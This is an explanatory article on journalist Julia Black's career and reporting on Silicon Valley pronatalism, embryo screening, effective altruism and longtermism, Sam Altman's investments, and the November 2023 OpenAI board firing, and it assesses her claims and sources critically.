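# Julia Black's reporting on Sam Altman, effective altruism and Silicon Valley's AI circles

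## Who Julia Black is and the circles she reports on

Julia Black is an American journalist who writes long features about the people who run and fund the technology industry. Her subjects include Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz. She also writes about beliefs found in their circles, such as pronatalism, the belief that people should have more children. Its followers in the industry hold it mainly because they fear that falling birth rates threaten civilisation. Omidyar Network's short professional biography, *Julia Black*, also lists Christianity in tech, the industry's swing to the political right and the growing use of advanced reproductive technologies among her topics.

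Black covers artificial intelligence by reporting on the people who build and fund it, not by explaining how AI models work or testing what they can do. A few private companies develop the most capable systems, and the public has no direct vote on what they do, so the private convictions of their executives and investors can matter a good deal to everyone else. Those convictions are hard to document because companies write announcements to persuade, former colleagues have loyalties and grudges, and a reporter who dislikes a belief may describe it badly. These difficulties are relevant when reading any of Black's pieces.

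### Career

Black began in book publishing at HarperCollins and then moved to *Esquire*, where she wrote about pop culture and edited features, according to Chris Roush's *Insider hires Black as a correspondent* (2021), published on the business journalism trade site Talking Biz News. She also worked at the food magazine *Bon Appétit* and at Vox Media. Her published biographies give no dates for these jobs. Her staff page at The Information, a technology news site, lists Vox Media, *Esquire* and *Bon Appétit* in that order. If the most recent job is first, as is usual in such lists, she worked at *Bon Appétit* before the other two.

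She also covered the media business. Her author page at The Fine Print, a New York media-news site, lists articles on a failed relaunch of the gossip site Gawker, a contract dispute in the *New York Times* newsroom and a writing service that the news company Axios sells to corporate clients.

Insider, which has since returned to its earlier name, Business Insider, hired Black as a correspondent in November 2021. She had been freelancing for the site and had recently reported a story on Dave Portnoy, the owner of the sports media company Barstool Sports. Insider's global editor in chief, Nicholas Carlson, called her "persistent, fair, a talented writer", as Roush reported. She rose to senior correspondent and became known on this beat for her work at Insider: reports in 2022 on Musk's children and on pronatalism, and a profile of Altman in 2023.

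The Information then hired her to write features about the tech world's companies and people, according to Roush in *The Information hires Black to write features*. She started in July 2023 and wrote mostly for the site's Weekend section, including several features on the industry's turn to the right. At the beginning of 2025 she switched to covering technology policy and the Trump administration. She had left by 15 April, according to Roush (2025) in *Black departs The Information*, which gives no reason.

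Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has a biography of Black on its website because it named her in July 2025 as one of six journalists in its Reporters in Residence programme (Omidyar Network, 2025). The programme supports freelances for six months with a monthly stipend, travel costs and introductions to the organisation's partners. Omidyar Network says the journalists keep full editorial control, but it has its own views about the industry. It wants digital technology to serve "shared power, prosperity, and possibility", and it asked this group of reporters to concentrate on AI rules and accountability, market concentration and the effects of technology on workers. Those views are relevant to anything Black wrote on the stipend. The money came after all of her work for Insider and The Information, so it has no bearing on those pieces.

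According to *Vanity Fair hires Black as tech and business correspondent* (Roush, 2025), the magazine hired Julia Black to cover technology and business from January 2026. Its February 2026 issue carried her feature *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* (Black, 2026), about John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who host TBPN, a daily podcast popular with start-up founders and investors. The article opens after a taping, with the two men worrying about the 36-inch gong they strike when a guest has raised money.

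### How she works and who reads her

Black described her methods at length to Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the tech industry, in *Pronatalism and Silicon Valley's Right-Wing Turn*, an episode of his podcast Tech Won't Save Us released on 18 May 2023. She was still at Insider and had just published the Altman profile. The podcast is openly critical of Silicon Valley, and Marx agreed with nearly everything she told him, so he seldom pressed her to defend a claim.

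Black said she was interested in the conversations that very rich and powerful people hold behind closed doors, and in how those conversations affect everyone else. Her work often starts with a tip. A source in Austin told her that Musk had more children than the public knew of, and that this was part of a worldview. She nearly dropped the lead because it sounded mad. But Musk was tweeting about population and civilisation at the same time, so she reported further and found that he had twins with Shivon Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company Neuralink.

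Her pieces combine on-the-record interviews with claims from unnamed sources, which are harder to assess. Musk's father, Errol, spoke to her by name, so readers can compare his remarks with what is publicly known of him, including his bad relationship with his son. Her statement to Marx that Musk thinks wealth directly reflects IQ rests on unnamed people who know Musk. They may well be right, but outsiders can't judge how close they were to him or whether he was being serious, and a belief can't be checked against records the way a birth can. Black also consults specialists, and told Tech Won't Save Us that geneticists had disputed whether the embryo-selection technologies that some pronatalists count on would work at all.

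On objectivity, she described herself as a traditional reporter, one who talks to many people, prints the facts and lets readers decide. She added that it would be ridiculous to pretend that reporters have no values of their own. Hers are easy to see in the interview. She said her subjects' habit of reducing life to data and metrics was what most fascinated her about them and most alienated her from them.

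Where Black's work appears also affects who reads it and how. The Information sells subscriptions, group plans for companies, and databases covering subjects such as organisation charts and AI data centres; it invites subscribers to meet others "who are serious about tech and business". Its likely readers are investors, executives and employees of the companies it covers. A feature there can quickly reach the people it describes and their colleagues, while most of the public never sees it. Other people tend to encounter it through another outlet's summary or a quotation on social media, where its qualifications are easily lost. *Vanity Fair*, a general magazine, gives her a broader readership.

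### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

Three terms recur in coverage of these circles, and writers often run them together.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. At its simplest, it compares charities by results. If one programme saves a life for a few thousand dollars and another for a few hundred thousand, a donor should prefer the first. Much of the movement's money has gone to malaria nets and similar measures in poor countries, and some to farm animal welfare. Another part works on risks from AI.

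Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that future people matter morally, that there could be a vast number of them, and that some present actions can affect whether they exist or how well they live. Suppose that 100 billion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. An action that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth 100,000 lives in expectation, more than almost any charity could save directly. Critics object that nobody can forecast effects so far ahead, that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can justify nearly anything, and that failing to bring a person into existence harms no one. Many effective altruists are also unpersuaded and give to present-day causes.

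The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with EA, but many AI safety researchers have no connection with EA. Some of the community's founding figures, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, were warning about superhuman AI years before EA had a name. Yudkowsky also helped to create the "rationalist" community, an online and Bay Area subculture devoted to clearer reasoning, from which both EA and AI safety drew many recruits. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in EA, paid for a considerable share of early AI safety work. Worrying about AI does not require longtermism, since a person who expects dangerous systems within a decade or two can be concerned for people who are already alive.

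In 2023 Black described these circles differently, telling Tech Won't Save Us that she had taken an interest in "TESCREAL", an acronym coined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism (four creeds about transcending human biology, achieving superhuman intelligence or expanding into space), plus rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. She thought these were connected and that rationalism, which she saw as a wish to optimise everything and strip out feeling and fairness, encompassed the rest. She also thought much of TESCREAL was tied to the industry's move to the right, and she saw fascist leanings in parts of it.

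This is partly true, since the groups share members, donors and a taste for quantification. Black's most startling claim about longtermism, that it seeks to protect simulated minds running on microchips in space, also has a basis in the literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included simulated lives in his 2003 estimate of how much value the future might hold. But the longtermist argument works just as well for ordinary people on Earth, and many longtermists apply it only to them.

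The charge that all seven creeds serve to elevate an elite fits EA poorly. The movement starts from the premise that everyone's interests count equally wherever they live, and surveys of its members have found that most are left of centre. A critic can reply that, despite this premise, a few donors have held great power in practice. The obvious example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was among EA's largest funders until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. That complaint is about who holds the money, and it can be true even if the seven creeds are not one programme. Black's reporting on particular people should therefore be considered separately from the grand scheme she fitted them into in this interview.

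### What she has said about AI

Black's main complaint was that AI companies did not adequately explain their products or get the public's consent. She compared AI in 2023 with social media ten or fifteen years earlier, when she had joined Instagram with no idea how it would make money from her. She argued that social media leaders understood that their business depended on gathering data and changing behaviour, but users found out once they were hooked. She felt that the public was "being opted in" again with AI. She thought executives who take on so much influence should communicate almost as politicians have to, and she was troubled that Altman, pressed several times, could not describe how his products would change an ordinary person's life.

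She also named particular harms, including fabricated video and audio, which she expected to confuse voters at the next American election and make people trust what they saw less. Another was teenagers preferring a chatbot to their friends, which a psychologist had told her about. She wanted government and the industry to cooperate more, but doubted Washington's competence and dismissed a White House meeting with AI executives that month as a show. She told Marx that conversations with knowledgeable people in AI generally left her "petrified".

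Black took no position on AI risk in the AI safety community's sense. She mentioned the possibility that AI "kills us all" as an aside, which she said she always adds when repeating the industry's promises. She did not say how likely she thought it was, whether the technical arguments for it convinced her, or whether companies should slow down. Her criticism of longtermism does not reveal her view either, because someone can reject that philosophy and still think the danger is real.

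### OpenAI's board in 2023

Many of these circles overlapped at OpenAI, whose unusual structure gave a handful of people formal control over the company. Altman, Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. The research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that could take investment and give employees a stake. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

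The nonprofit's board still governed the commercial company, and it owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars by early 2023 but had no seat on the board. Most directors held no equity in the company, so that they would be free to put safety ahead of revenue. The board's control had a practical weakness, because the company depended on Microsoft's money and computers and on staff who could leave, and the board had no legal authority over either.

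Zilis was on OpenAI's board when Black reported on her twins with Musk in 2022. She left the board in March 2023, and two other directors left that year, which reduced it from nine members to six and meant that four votes made a majority. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had served on the board of a leading EA charity.

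## 2022: Elon Musk's children, pronatalism and effective altruism

On 6 July 2022, Insider published Black's report on Musk's twins with Shivon Zilis, the Neuralink executive and OpenAI director. Zilis had given birth in November 2021 and kept the father's identity secret.

Black had a court document showing that Musk and Zilis petitioned in April 2022 to give the twins their father's surname and move their mother's into their middle names. The Jerusalem Post reported that a docket summary on the legal database Westlaw showed the same petition, and that a judge signed the order on 11 May. Musk didn't dispute the story. The day after it was published, he tweeted that he was doing his "best to help the underpopulation crisis" and called a collapsing birth rate the biggest danger civilisation faces, according to Fortune (2022).

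The filing identified the parents but contained little about their relationship. Zilis told colleagues that she had conceived through IVF and that there was no romance. Reuters could not verify her account (*Musk tests limits of governance by having children with aide*, 2022). Neuralink's handbook barred "close personal friendships" between managers and the people who report to them. Reuters asked nine governance experts whether having children by IVF with a subordinate broke that rule. Four thought it did, and the other five disagreed or could not decide.

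Zilis testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Hadas Gold's CNN report *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* (2026), she said that the twins were conceived by IVF after Musk offered to be a donor in late 2020, and that she had signed a confidentiality agreement so strict that even her father did not know. She also described a single romantic encounter with Musk years earlier.

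The trial also made her seat at OpenAI look more important than it had in 2022. In 2018, after Musk left the board, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the board let her remain a director because she had called the relationship platonic. But she voted for a $10 billion Microsoft investment that Musk fiercely criticised, and testified that the relationship had not affected her conduct. The evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest, but not that she voted as Musk wished.

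### The Collinses and their arithmetic

Black examined the belief behind Musk's tweet in *Billionaires like Elon Musk want to save civilization*, a long feature published by Insider on 17 November 2022 and later retitled *Can Super Babies Save the World?* It began with a tip about Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos and counted Sam Altman among its early investors. The tip led her to two of the company's customers, Simone and Malcolm Collins, who invited her to stay at their Pennsylvania farmhouse before they had spoken by phone.

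The couple worked in venture capital and private equity and had founded a nonprofit initiative, Pronatalist.org, the year before. Simone had also been managing director of Dialog, a private retreat co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. They had two sons, were expecting a daughter and planned to have between seven and thirteen children. Friends had warned them not to talk to Black, but the couple wanted to make pronatalism seem fashionable and acceptable, and thought other pronatalists were too secretive.

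Malcolm became preoccupied with birth rates while working in South Korea, where women were having about 0.8 children each. Malcolm and Simone Collins set out their case at length in *Demographic Collapse* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They calculated that if the Korean rate settled at 0.7, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, 12 grandchildren and only 4 great-grandchildren. They expected public finances to fail well before that. If a city spends half its budget on pensions and debt, losing 30% of its tax revenue cuts the money left for everything else by 60%.

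This is a real problem for places whose populations shrink quickly, but it is much less clear whether it threatens civilisation. Black reported that demographers expect migration from growing countries to help stabilise the others. That helps individual countries for some decades, but it is a weaker answer for the end of the century. She also cited a forecast in *The Lancet* that fertility will be below replacement level in 183 of 195 countries by then.

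The Collinses' own remedy is much harder to take seriously. Black reported their calculation that if each of their descendants has at least eight children for 11 generations, the family will outnumber the current human population. Eight to the 11th power is about 8.6 billion, and the world's population reached 8 billion that month. But the calculation works only if every descendant marries outside the family. The tenth generation would have about 1.07 billion members and need as many unrelated spouses. If the descendants all married each other, each generation would be only four times the size of the last, and the eleventh would have 2 × 4¹¹ members, or about 8.4 million. The Collinses acknowledged in their post that they were assuming no interbreeding, a condition missing from Black's article.

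They also need nearly every child to stay in the family culture. Their post cites an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that 80% of children leave the Quiverfull movement, whose ultra-religious families often have ten or more. If the Collinses lost children at that rate, each member would have on average 1.6 children who stayed instead of eight, and the eleventh generation would contain about 176 people who still followed the plan. The couple reply that the children who leave take their genes with them, so later generations will be more loyal. That might happen over a very long time, but the plan has to survive its first few generations before selection can help much.

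Black reported that they believe support for gay rights, women's education and climate activism is genetically coded, and that it could disappear because people who hold these values have few children. In their post they cite twin research that attributes about 40% of political affiliation to genes. But such a figure describes differences between people in one population at one time, and doesn't show that a society's values follow its gene pool. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter to about 70% in 25 years, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

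### Choosing an embryo

Clinics have long checked IVF embryos for extra chromosomes and single-gene disorders. Genomic Prediction was one of the first companies to sell polygenic screening, or PGT-P, which covers traits influenced by thousands of genetic variants, each with a small effect. A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, and software adds up the variants, using weights estimated from studies of the genes and health of many adults. The total score ranks the embryos by relative risk.

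The Collinses had already been through five rounds of IVF when Simone heard the company's co-founder, Stephen Hsu, on a podcast. They did a sixth round to use his test. The test officially covered 11 conditions, including schizophrenia and five types of cancer, but the company let the couple have the raw data. They took it to SelfDecode, a firm that normally analyses adults' DNA, for what they called "the fun stuff".

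Simone showed Black the resulting spreadsheet, which had a row for each embryo and red and green numbers for risks from heart disease to headaches. The couple cared most about what they called "mental-performance-adjacent traits", such as low mood, brain fog, anxiety and ADHD. They ignored the score for autism, which Simone has and regards as partly an advantage. They chose embryo number 3, which scored 1.9, and named her Titan Invictus. Black did not explain the scale or give the other embryos' scores, so readers can't tell how far ahead number 3 was.

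Choosing among embryos probably could not raise a child's IQ very far, because embryos from the same parents are genetically similar and the scores predict little. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. Siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.05 ÷ 2), or about 2.4 points. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is less than 3 points. The child's actual IQ could easily be well above or below the prediction.

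Black quoted the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, who reasonably doubted how much genes contribute to many of the traits the couple wanted. But she went too far in writing that behavioural genetics is "heavily contested — if not outright rejected". Twin and adoption studies have repeatedly found that genes influence personality and mental ability. The serious disputes are about how large and direct the effects are, whether anyone can usefully predict them for one embryo, and what society should do with such predictions.

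Altman had invested in a second company in the article, Conception, which is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. If it succeeds, older women could have genetic children, and two men could have them together. Altman, who is gay, had told an audience that year that he thought "having a lot of kids is great" and wanted to do so himself. Black also linked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of Recursion Pharmaceuticals, to Conception, and called both top EA donors.

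She pointed out that the two technologies could work together, since plentiful eggs would give parents many more embryos to choose from. But the benefit grows slowly. On the assumptions above, choosing from 100 embryos instead of five would raise the expected gain from about 3 IQ points to about 6.

These investments show that Altman wanted the technology to exist, but not that he shared the Collinses' fears about civilisation. As a man who wanted children with another man, he had an obvious personal reason to back Conception. Black also presented no evidence that Musk had screened any embryos.

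Her evidence about Musk's motives came largely from unnamed people. One who had worked with him recalled that he spoke as early as 2005 of "populating the world with his offspring". Another said that he urged "all the rich men he knew" to have as many children as possible. Zilis's testimony in 2026 partly supports the second account. Gold quoted her as saying that Musk "was encouraging everyone around him to have kids", though that wording is not specific to rich men.

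### Pronatalism, longtermism and EA

The Collinses told Black that pronatalism was a natural extension of transhumanism, longtermism and effective altruism. Black also saw a connection between these movements, which she said shared a fixation on the future. She cited several people and documents as evidence, but they vary a good deal in what they prove.

Pronatalism's philosophical connection to effective altruism is real but weak. Many longtermists think an additional happy life makes the world better, and a pronatalist can start from the same premise. But most longtermists put preventing extinction first, and a falling population leaves centuries to change course. Those who expect powerful AI soon have even less reason to prioritize birth rates, since a child born in 2022 will not start work until the 2040s. The Collinses conceded much of this in *Demographic Collapse*, where they called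 AI the biggest wild card and accepted that population decline will not matter if people fail to make advanced AI safe.

Black quoted Nick Bostrom as worrying that low fertility among "intellectually talented individuals" could bring down "advanced civilized society". The phrases come from his 2002 paper on existential risks, which included the idea in a long list of possible dangers but largely dismissed it. Bostrom noted that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the question moot. The passage is fair evidence that an influential longtermist took the idea seriously enough to list it, but not that he thought it likely to cause disaster.

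Her treatment of William MacAskill has a similar problem. In a chapter on technological stagnation in his book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that a shrinking population would produce fewer researchers and slower progress. Black wrote that one solution he offered was cloning or genetically optimising a small group of people to have "Einstein-level research abilities". MacAskill did write that this could compensate for having fewer people, but in the same paragraph he said that the world's decision not to pursue human cloning "may well be for the best", because cloning could help bad values to become permanent. Black left out that reservation, which makes a possibility he was wary of look like a proposal. She did tell readers that he had never explicitly endorsed pronatalism and had declined an interview.

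Black also wrongly placed MacAskill at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at the university and worked at its Global Priorities Institute. The error matters a little because Black described Musk as a major donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, which made MacAskill seem more closely tied to Musk's funding than he was.

Text messages between Musk and MacAskill, which emerged in Musk's legal fight with Twitter, show only that they knew each other. MacAskill offered to introduce Musk to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was interested in Twitter, and the two didn't discuss birth rates. Musk's tweet in August 2022 recommending MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy" is better evidence of shared belief. But agreeing with a book about the long-run future doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and MacAskill can't be held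 responsible for what Musk takes from it.

Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism who helped coin "TESCREAL", told Black that longtermism implies that people in rich countries matter more. Elsewhere, Torres has based this charge on a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country might do more for the long-run future because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Longtermists reply that this is a claim about side effects and that everyone's life has the same value in itself. That is correct as far as it goes, but a donor who accepted Beckstead's argument could still end up neglecting the poor, so the objection deserves a better answer.

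Black described EA as "currently focused on preventing artificial intelligence from wiping out the human population", which was wrong as a description of its spending. GiveWell, the charity evaluator closest to the movement, directed more than $400 million in 2022, mostly to health programmes in poor countries. That was much more than donors spent on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's listed grants from around that year include AI alignment research, but also syphilis genome sequencing and the welfare of broiler chickens. Black's description fits the movement's attention better, because AI had become a leading concern for many of its prominent figures and new recruits.

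The best-documented link between pronatalism and EA is the donor Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $482,000 from him for Pronatalist.org, a grant Black's feature did not mention. Tallinn is a major funder of AI safety, and the largest grant in the same round, almost $2.2 million, was for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems safe. The Collinses' grant was about 5% of the roughly $9.5 million listed. It doesn't show that the wider EA community approved, because the fund's process favours projects that excite at least one assessor over projects that all of them like.

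On 12 November, the day after Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, Simone Collins texted Black that "our faction" was now "100X more likely" to become dominant in EA. She described this faction as more conservative and pronatalist, and likely to fund itself.

Effective altruists showed little sign of wanting this. Users of their forum heavily downvoted the Collinses' post, and several who discussed Black's article there wanted nothing to do with the couple's ideas. One, a parent who wanted more children, compared the eight-child plan to counting on regular lottery wins. Another supporter of larger families rejected the claims about the collapse of civilisation. Another objection, peculiar to EA, was that more people would eat more meat and so cause more animals to suffer. A few users argued that the community should debate pronatalism on its merits before disowning it, which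 is reasonable and quite different from adopting it.

The feature contains Black's fullest known discussion of EA, and she does not appear to have published a separate investigation of it. Ellen Huet of *Bloomberg Businessweek* wrote the well-known article from the following March about abuse in the Bay Area's overlapping rationalist and EA circles.

### Reactions and later developments

Black's feature came early in a run of profiles. The *New York Post* followed in January 2023 and the London *Telegraph* in April, according to BioEdge's *Pronatalism continues to intrigue the media*. This coverage can fairly be criticized for giving the Collinses, who wanted publicity, a great deal of it. Black questioned them about eugenics and quoted people who found the movement elitist, but most of her scenes come from the couple's home and their own account of themselves. Several insiders told her that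 falling birth rates were a common topic at private gatherings in Austin and elsewhere, but none of them could say how many people in technology shared the Collinses' views.

Some criticism came from the right. Simone had told Black that she was eliminating only from her own genetic pool, since the embryos were "all only Malcolm and me". Students for Life (2023), an American anti-abortion group, quoted the remark and objected that the frozen embryos were more than that. People who consider an embryo a person believe it is wrong to choose one and discard others, whatever the test measures. Nearly all the pronatalists Black interviewed called themselves pro-choice, so the broader campaign for larger families is deeply divided on this issue.

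Bioethicists have focused on who benefits. Martschenko and Brown, writing for the Hastings Center, argue that the movement's leaders in technology use prohibitively expensive screening to encourage a select group to have the most and the "best" children. If the cost falls, as it has for other kinds of genetic testing, the objection about access would be much weaker, but the assumption that some people's children are worth more to the future would remain.

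Hope not Hate, a British anti-racism group, calls the Collinses the de facto spokespeople for pronatalism in an investigation that also covers the far-right German party AfD and its slogan "Larger Families instead of Mass Immigration". Malcolm has denied that the couple's concern about population decline is code for concern about white Christians. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that white Christians and Jews resist population decline best among groups in rich countries, and the couple's forum post lists Koreans, Parsis and Jains among the cultures most at risk. This answers the charge about white Christians, but not the objections that the couple treat social values as inherited traits and that, as they told Black, they would rather improve education for the top 0.1% than for the bottom 10%.

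The faction Simone had in mind found its allies on the American right rather than in EA. The March 2025 Natal Conference in Austin brought technologists together with religious traditionalists and far-right activists. That spring the Collinses sent the Trump White House draft executive orders, including one that would award a medal to mothers of six or more children.

Embryo screening has also become more open. In 2022 Simone told Black that two start-ups were secretly raising money to test for "the fun stuff", because they expected a public outcry. By 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly selling predictions of embryos' intelligence. Genetic Literacy Project's *The potential dark side of the elitist movement* (2026) names Altman, Musk and Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as seeking the "best" babies possible. Altman and Armstrong have also backed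 Preventive, which raised about $30 million in 2025 to research editing embryos' genes. Editing would let parents change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among existing embryos.

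## 2023: the Sam Altman profile and the week he was fired

Altman appeared in Black's pronatalism feature only as an investor in fertility companies. In spring 2023 she published a long profile of him in Insider, *Inside Sam Altman's world, where truth is stranger than fiction*. ChatGPT had made him famous in a few months, and most readers knew little about him. OpenAI's board fired him that November. Black had moved to The Information by then, and she and her colleague Paris Martineau wrote an account of the five days it took him to get his job back.

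### The orb and the investments

The profile describes a February evening when about 20 cryptocurrency enthusiasts gathered at Altman's house to see a metal orb that scans people's eyes. The orb belongs to Worldcoin, a company he co-founded. It photographs a person's irises, and software turns the pattern into a code and checks it against those already registered. Newcomers receive a digital ID that marks them as a unique human and, in many countries, some of the project's cryptocurrency. The argument for Worldcoin is that as AI gets better at imitating people, websites will need a way to tell humans from software. That prediction is reasonable, but Altman has a stake in both the problem and one of its remedies.

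Worldcoin launched its currency that July, and Fortune (2023) listed several controversies. *MIT Technology Review* had found evidence that the project used deceptive and exploitative means to sign people up in countries such as Indonesia and Ghana. European regulators were looking into its handling of biometric data. People were also selling IDs on a black market, which defeats their purpose because a buyer can pass as several people. Sam Bankman-Fried was among the early backers. By 2025, Worldcoin's parent company was aiming for 50 million verified people by the end of the year, about 0.6% of the world's population, according to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*. The ultimate goal is to sign up everyone.

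Black's larger subject was the network of friends, mentors and companies around Altman. Thiel was his mentor and supplied most of the $21 million for the investment fund Altman started with his brother in 2012, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*. Musk founded OpenAI with him and later became his bitter rival. Yet The Hustle's *We'll all be saying Sam Altman's name a lot*, a newsletter item that drew partly on Insider's reporting, lists Musk's company Neuralink among Altman's investments.

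He had also put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on extending healthy life. Those two investments total $555 million, more than The Hustle's estimate of roughly $500 million for his whole fortune. By June 2024 he held stakes in over 400 companies, worth about $2.8 billion. The press had probably underestimated his wealth a good deal in 2023.

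The size of the portfolio matters because some of these companies do business with OpenAI or its partners. In May 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, agreed to buy electricity from Helion, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion*. Altman stood to gain from the deal while negotiating with Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf, though the deal itself may have been sound. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the firing, has said that Altman has been transparent about his investments.

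### What Altman said, and what a friend said about him

Insider also ran a short companion article, *Inside OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's fixation on death and the apocalypse* (2023). Its evidence for a "fixation" is mixed. Altman's best-known remarks about preparing for disaster, including his stock of guns, gold and gas masks, came from a 2016 *New Yorker* interview. He told Insider by email that early in the pandemic he had disinfected his vegetables until his partner complained that dinner "smelled like a swimming pool". He presented this as a sign that he had gone too far.

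One unnamed investor friend claimed that Altman became more anxious to delay death after his father died in 2018. Altman replied on the record that anyone who loses a father young will wish for more time with him, which neither confirms nor denies the claim. The same friend said Altman thinks "we vastly underestimate risk in society", which is easier to believe because it fits what Altman has said publicly for years.

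Altman's investments show a strong interest in longevity. *MIT Technology Review* had already reported his stake in Retro on 8 March 2023, according to a bibliography by the writer Gwern. Altman had also joined the waiting list of Nectome, which was developing a way to preserve brains chemically in the hope that somebody would later learn to recover the memories. Business Insider overstated what Nectome could do when it described the company as promising to upload his brain to the cloud. Altman called the idea that he wanted to live forever a "caricature" and said he wanted to give people another ten healthy years, which is also Retro's stated goal.

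Altman told Insider he worried about AI a lot. "I do worry, of course," he said. When asked about employees' concerns over the risks, he answered, "We debate our approach frequently and carefully." Neither statement is very informative, because he didn't say which dangers worried him most or what would make OpenAI delay a model. A company can also debate safety constantly and still side with the people who want to launch.

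There is good evidence that some of his staff thought this was happening. Around the same time, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI, told the directors in an email that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third. The email became public only later. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later said its actual share was 1–2%. OpenAI disputes that the team received less than it was promised.

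Altman's public emphasis has changed with the occasion. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. On 16 November he told a business summit that the current models did not need heavy regulation, and that the next couple of generations probably wouldn't either. These positions are compatible, because someone can believe that today's systems are harmless and that later ones will be dangerous. But the later systems have now arrived, and his language is grave again. In September 2026 he said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

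### The five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a motor race, to a video call with the board and read out a statement dismissing him. The board told the public that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before it took effect. The next morning, OpenAI told its staff that his dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business, safety or security practices, according to a *New York Times* story that Deccan Herald republished as *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*.

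Because the directors explained so little, Altman's supporters quickly gained the advantage. Brockman resigned as president in protest. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They also had money at stake. Thrive, a venture capital firm, had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares. It suspended the deal and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Altman returned late on 21 November, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats.

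Martineau and Black published *From King to Exile to King Again* in The Information's *The Big Read* the next morning. The article opens at the business summit on the eve of the firing, where Altman shared a stage with rivals from Google and Meta. The moderator, Steve Jobs's widow Laurene Powell Jobs, asked whether AI could lead to "human catastrophe". Altman brushed the question aside, saying that "the current models are fine" and that some of the critics' safety concerns were misguided.

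The scene is well chosen because it records what Altman was saying in public about safety less than a day before he lost his job. Martineau and Black's comparison with Steve Jobs, whom Apple's board also pushed out, is less helpful. Jobs was away for about 12 years and built another company, while Altman came back in five days because staff, investors and Microsoft forced the board to back down. The comparison also favours Altman, since Jobs's later success made the directors who removed him look foolish.

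The article's standfirst called the episode "self-inflicted chaos", a fair description of how the board handled the announcement. The text outside the paywall does not attribute the decision to EA or explain what the directors thought Altman had concealed. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) found "a glimmer of an explanation" in a *New York Times* report from about the same time. It said the directors had been feuding for more than a year, notably over who should fill empty seats. Because that dispute had left the board so small, four people were enough to remove the chief executive.

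### Did effective altruism drive the board?

The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' beliefs. In an opinion piece for The Information, written while Altman was still out, he said that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI, which he imagined would include free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla disclosed that his firm had invested in OpenAI and described himself as its first venture investor, so he had a great deal to lose if the company fell apart. His opening argument contains no evidence about what the directors had discussed. He also criticized Toner's job title at Georgetown University.

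Others were more careful. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase attacked the board, but only if the firing was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down). Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement but conceded that nobody could be sure how much it had contributed to the firing.

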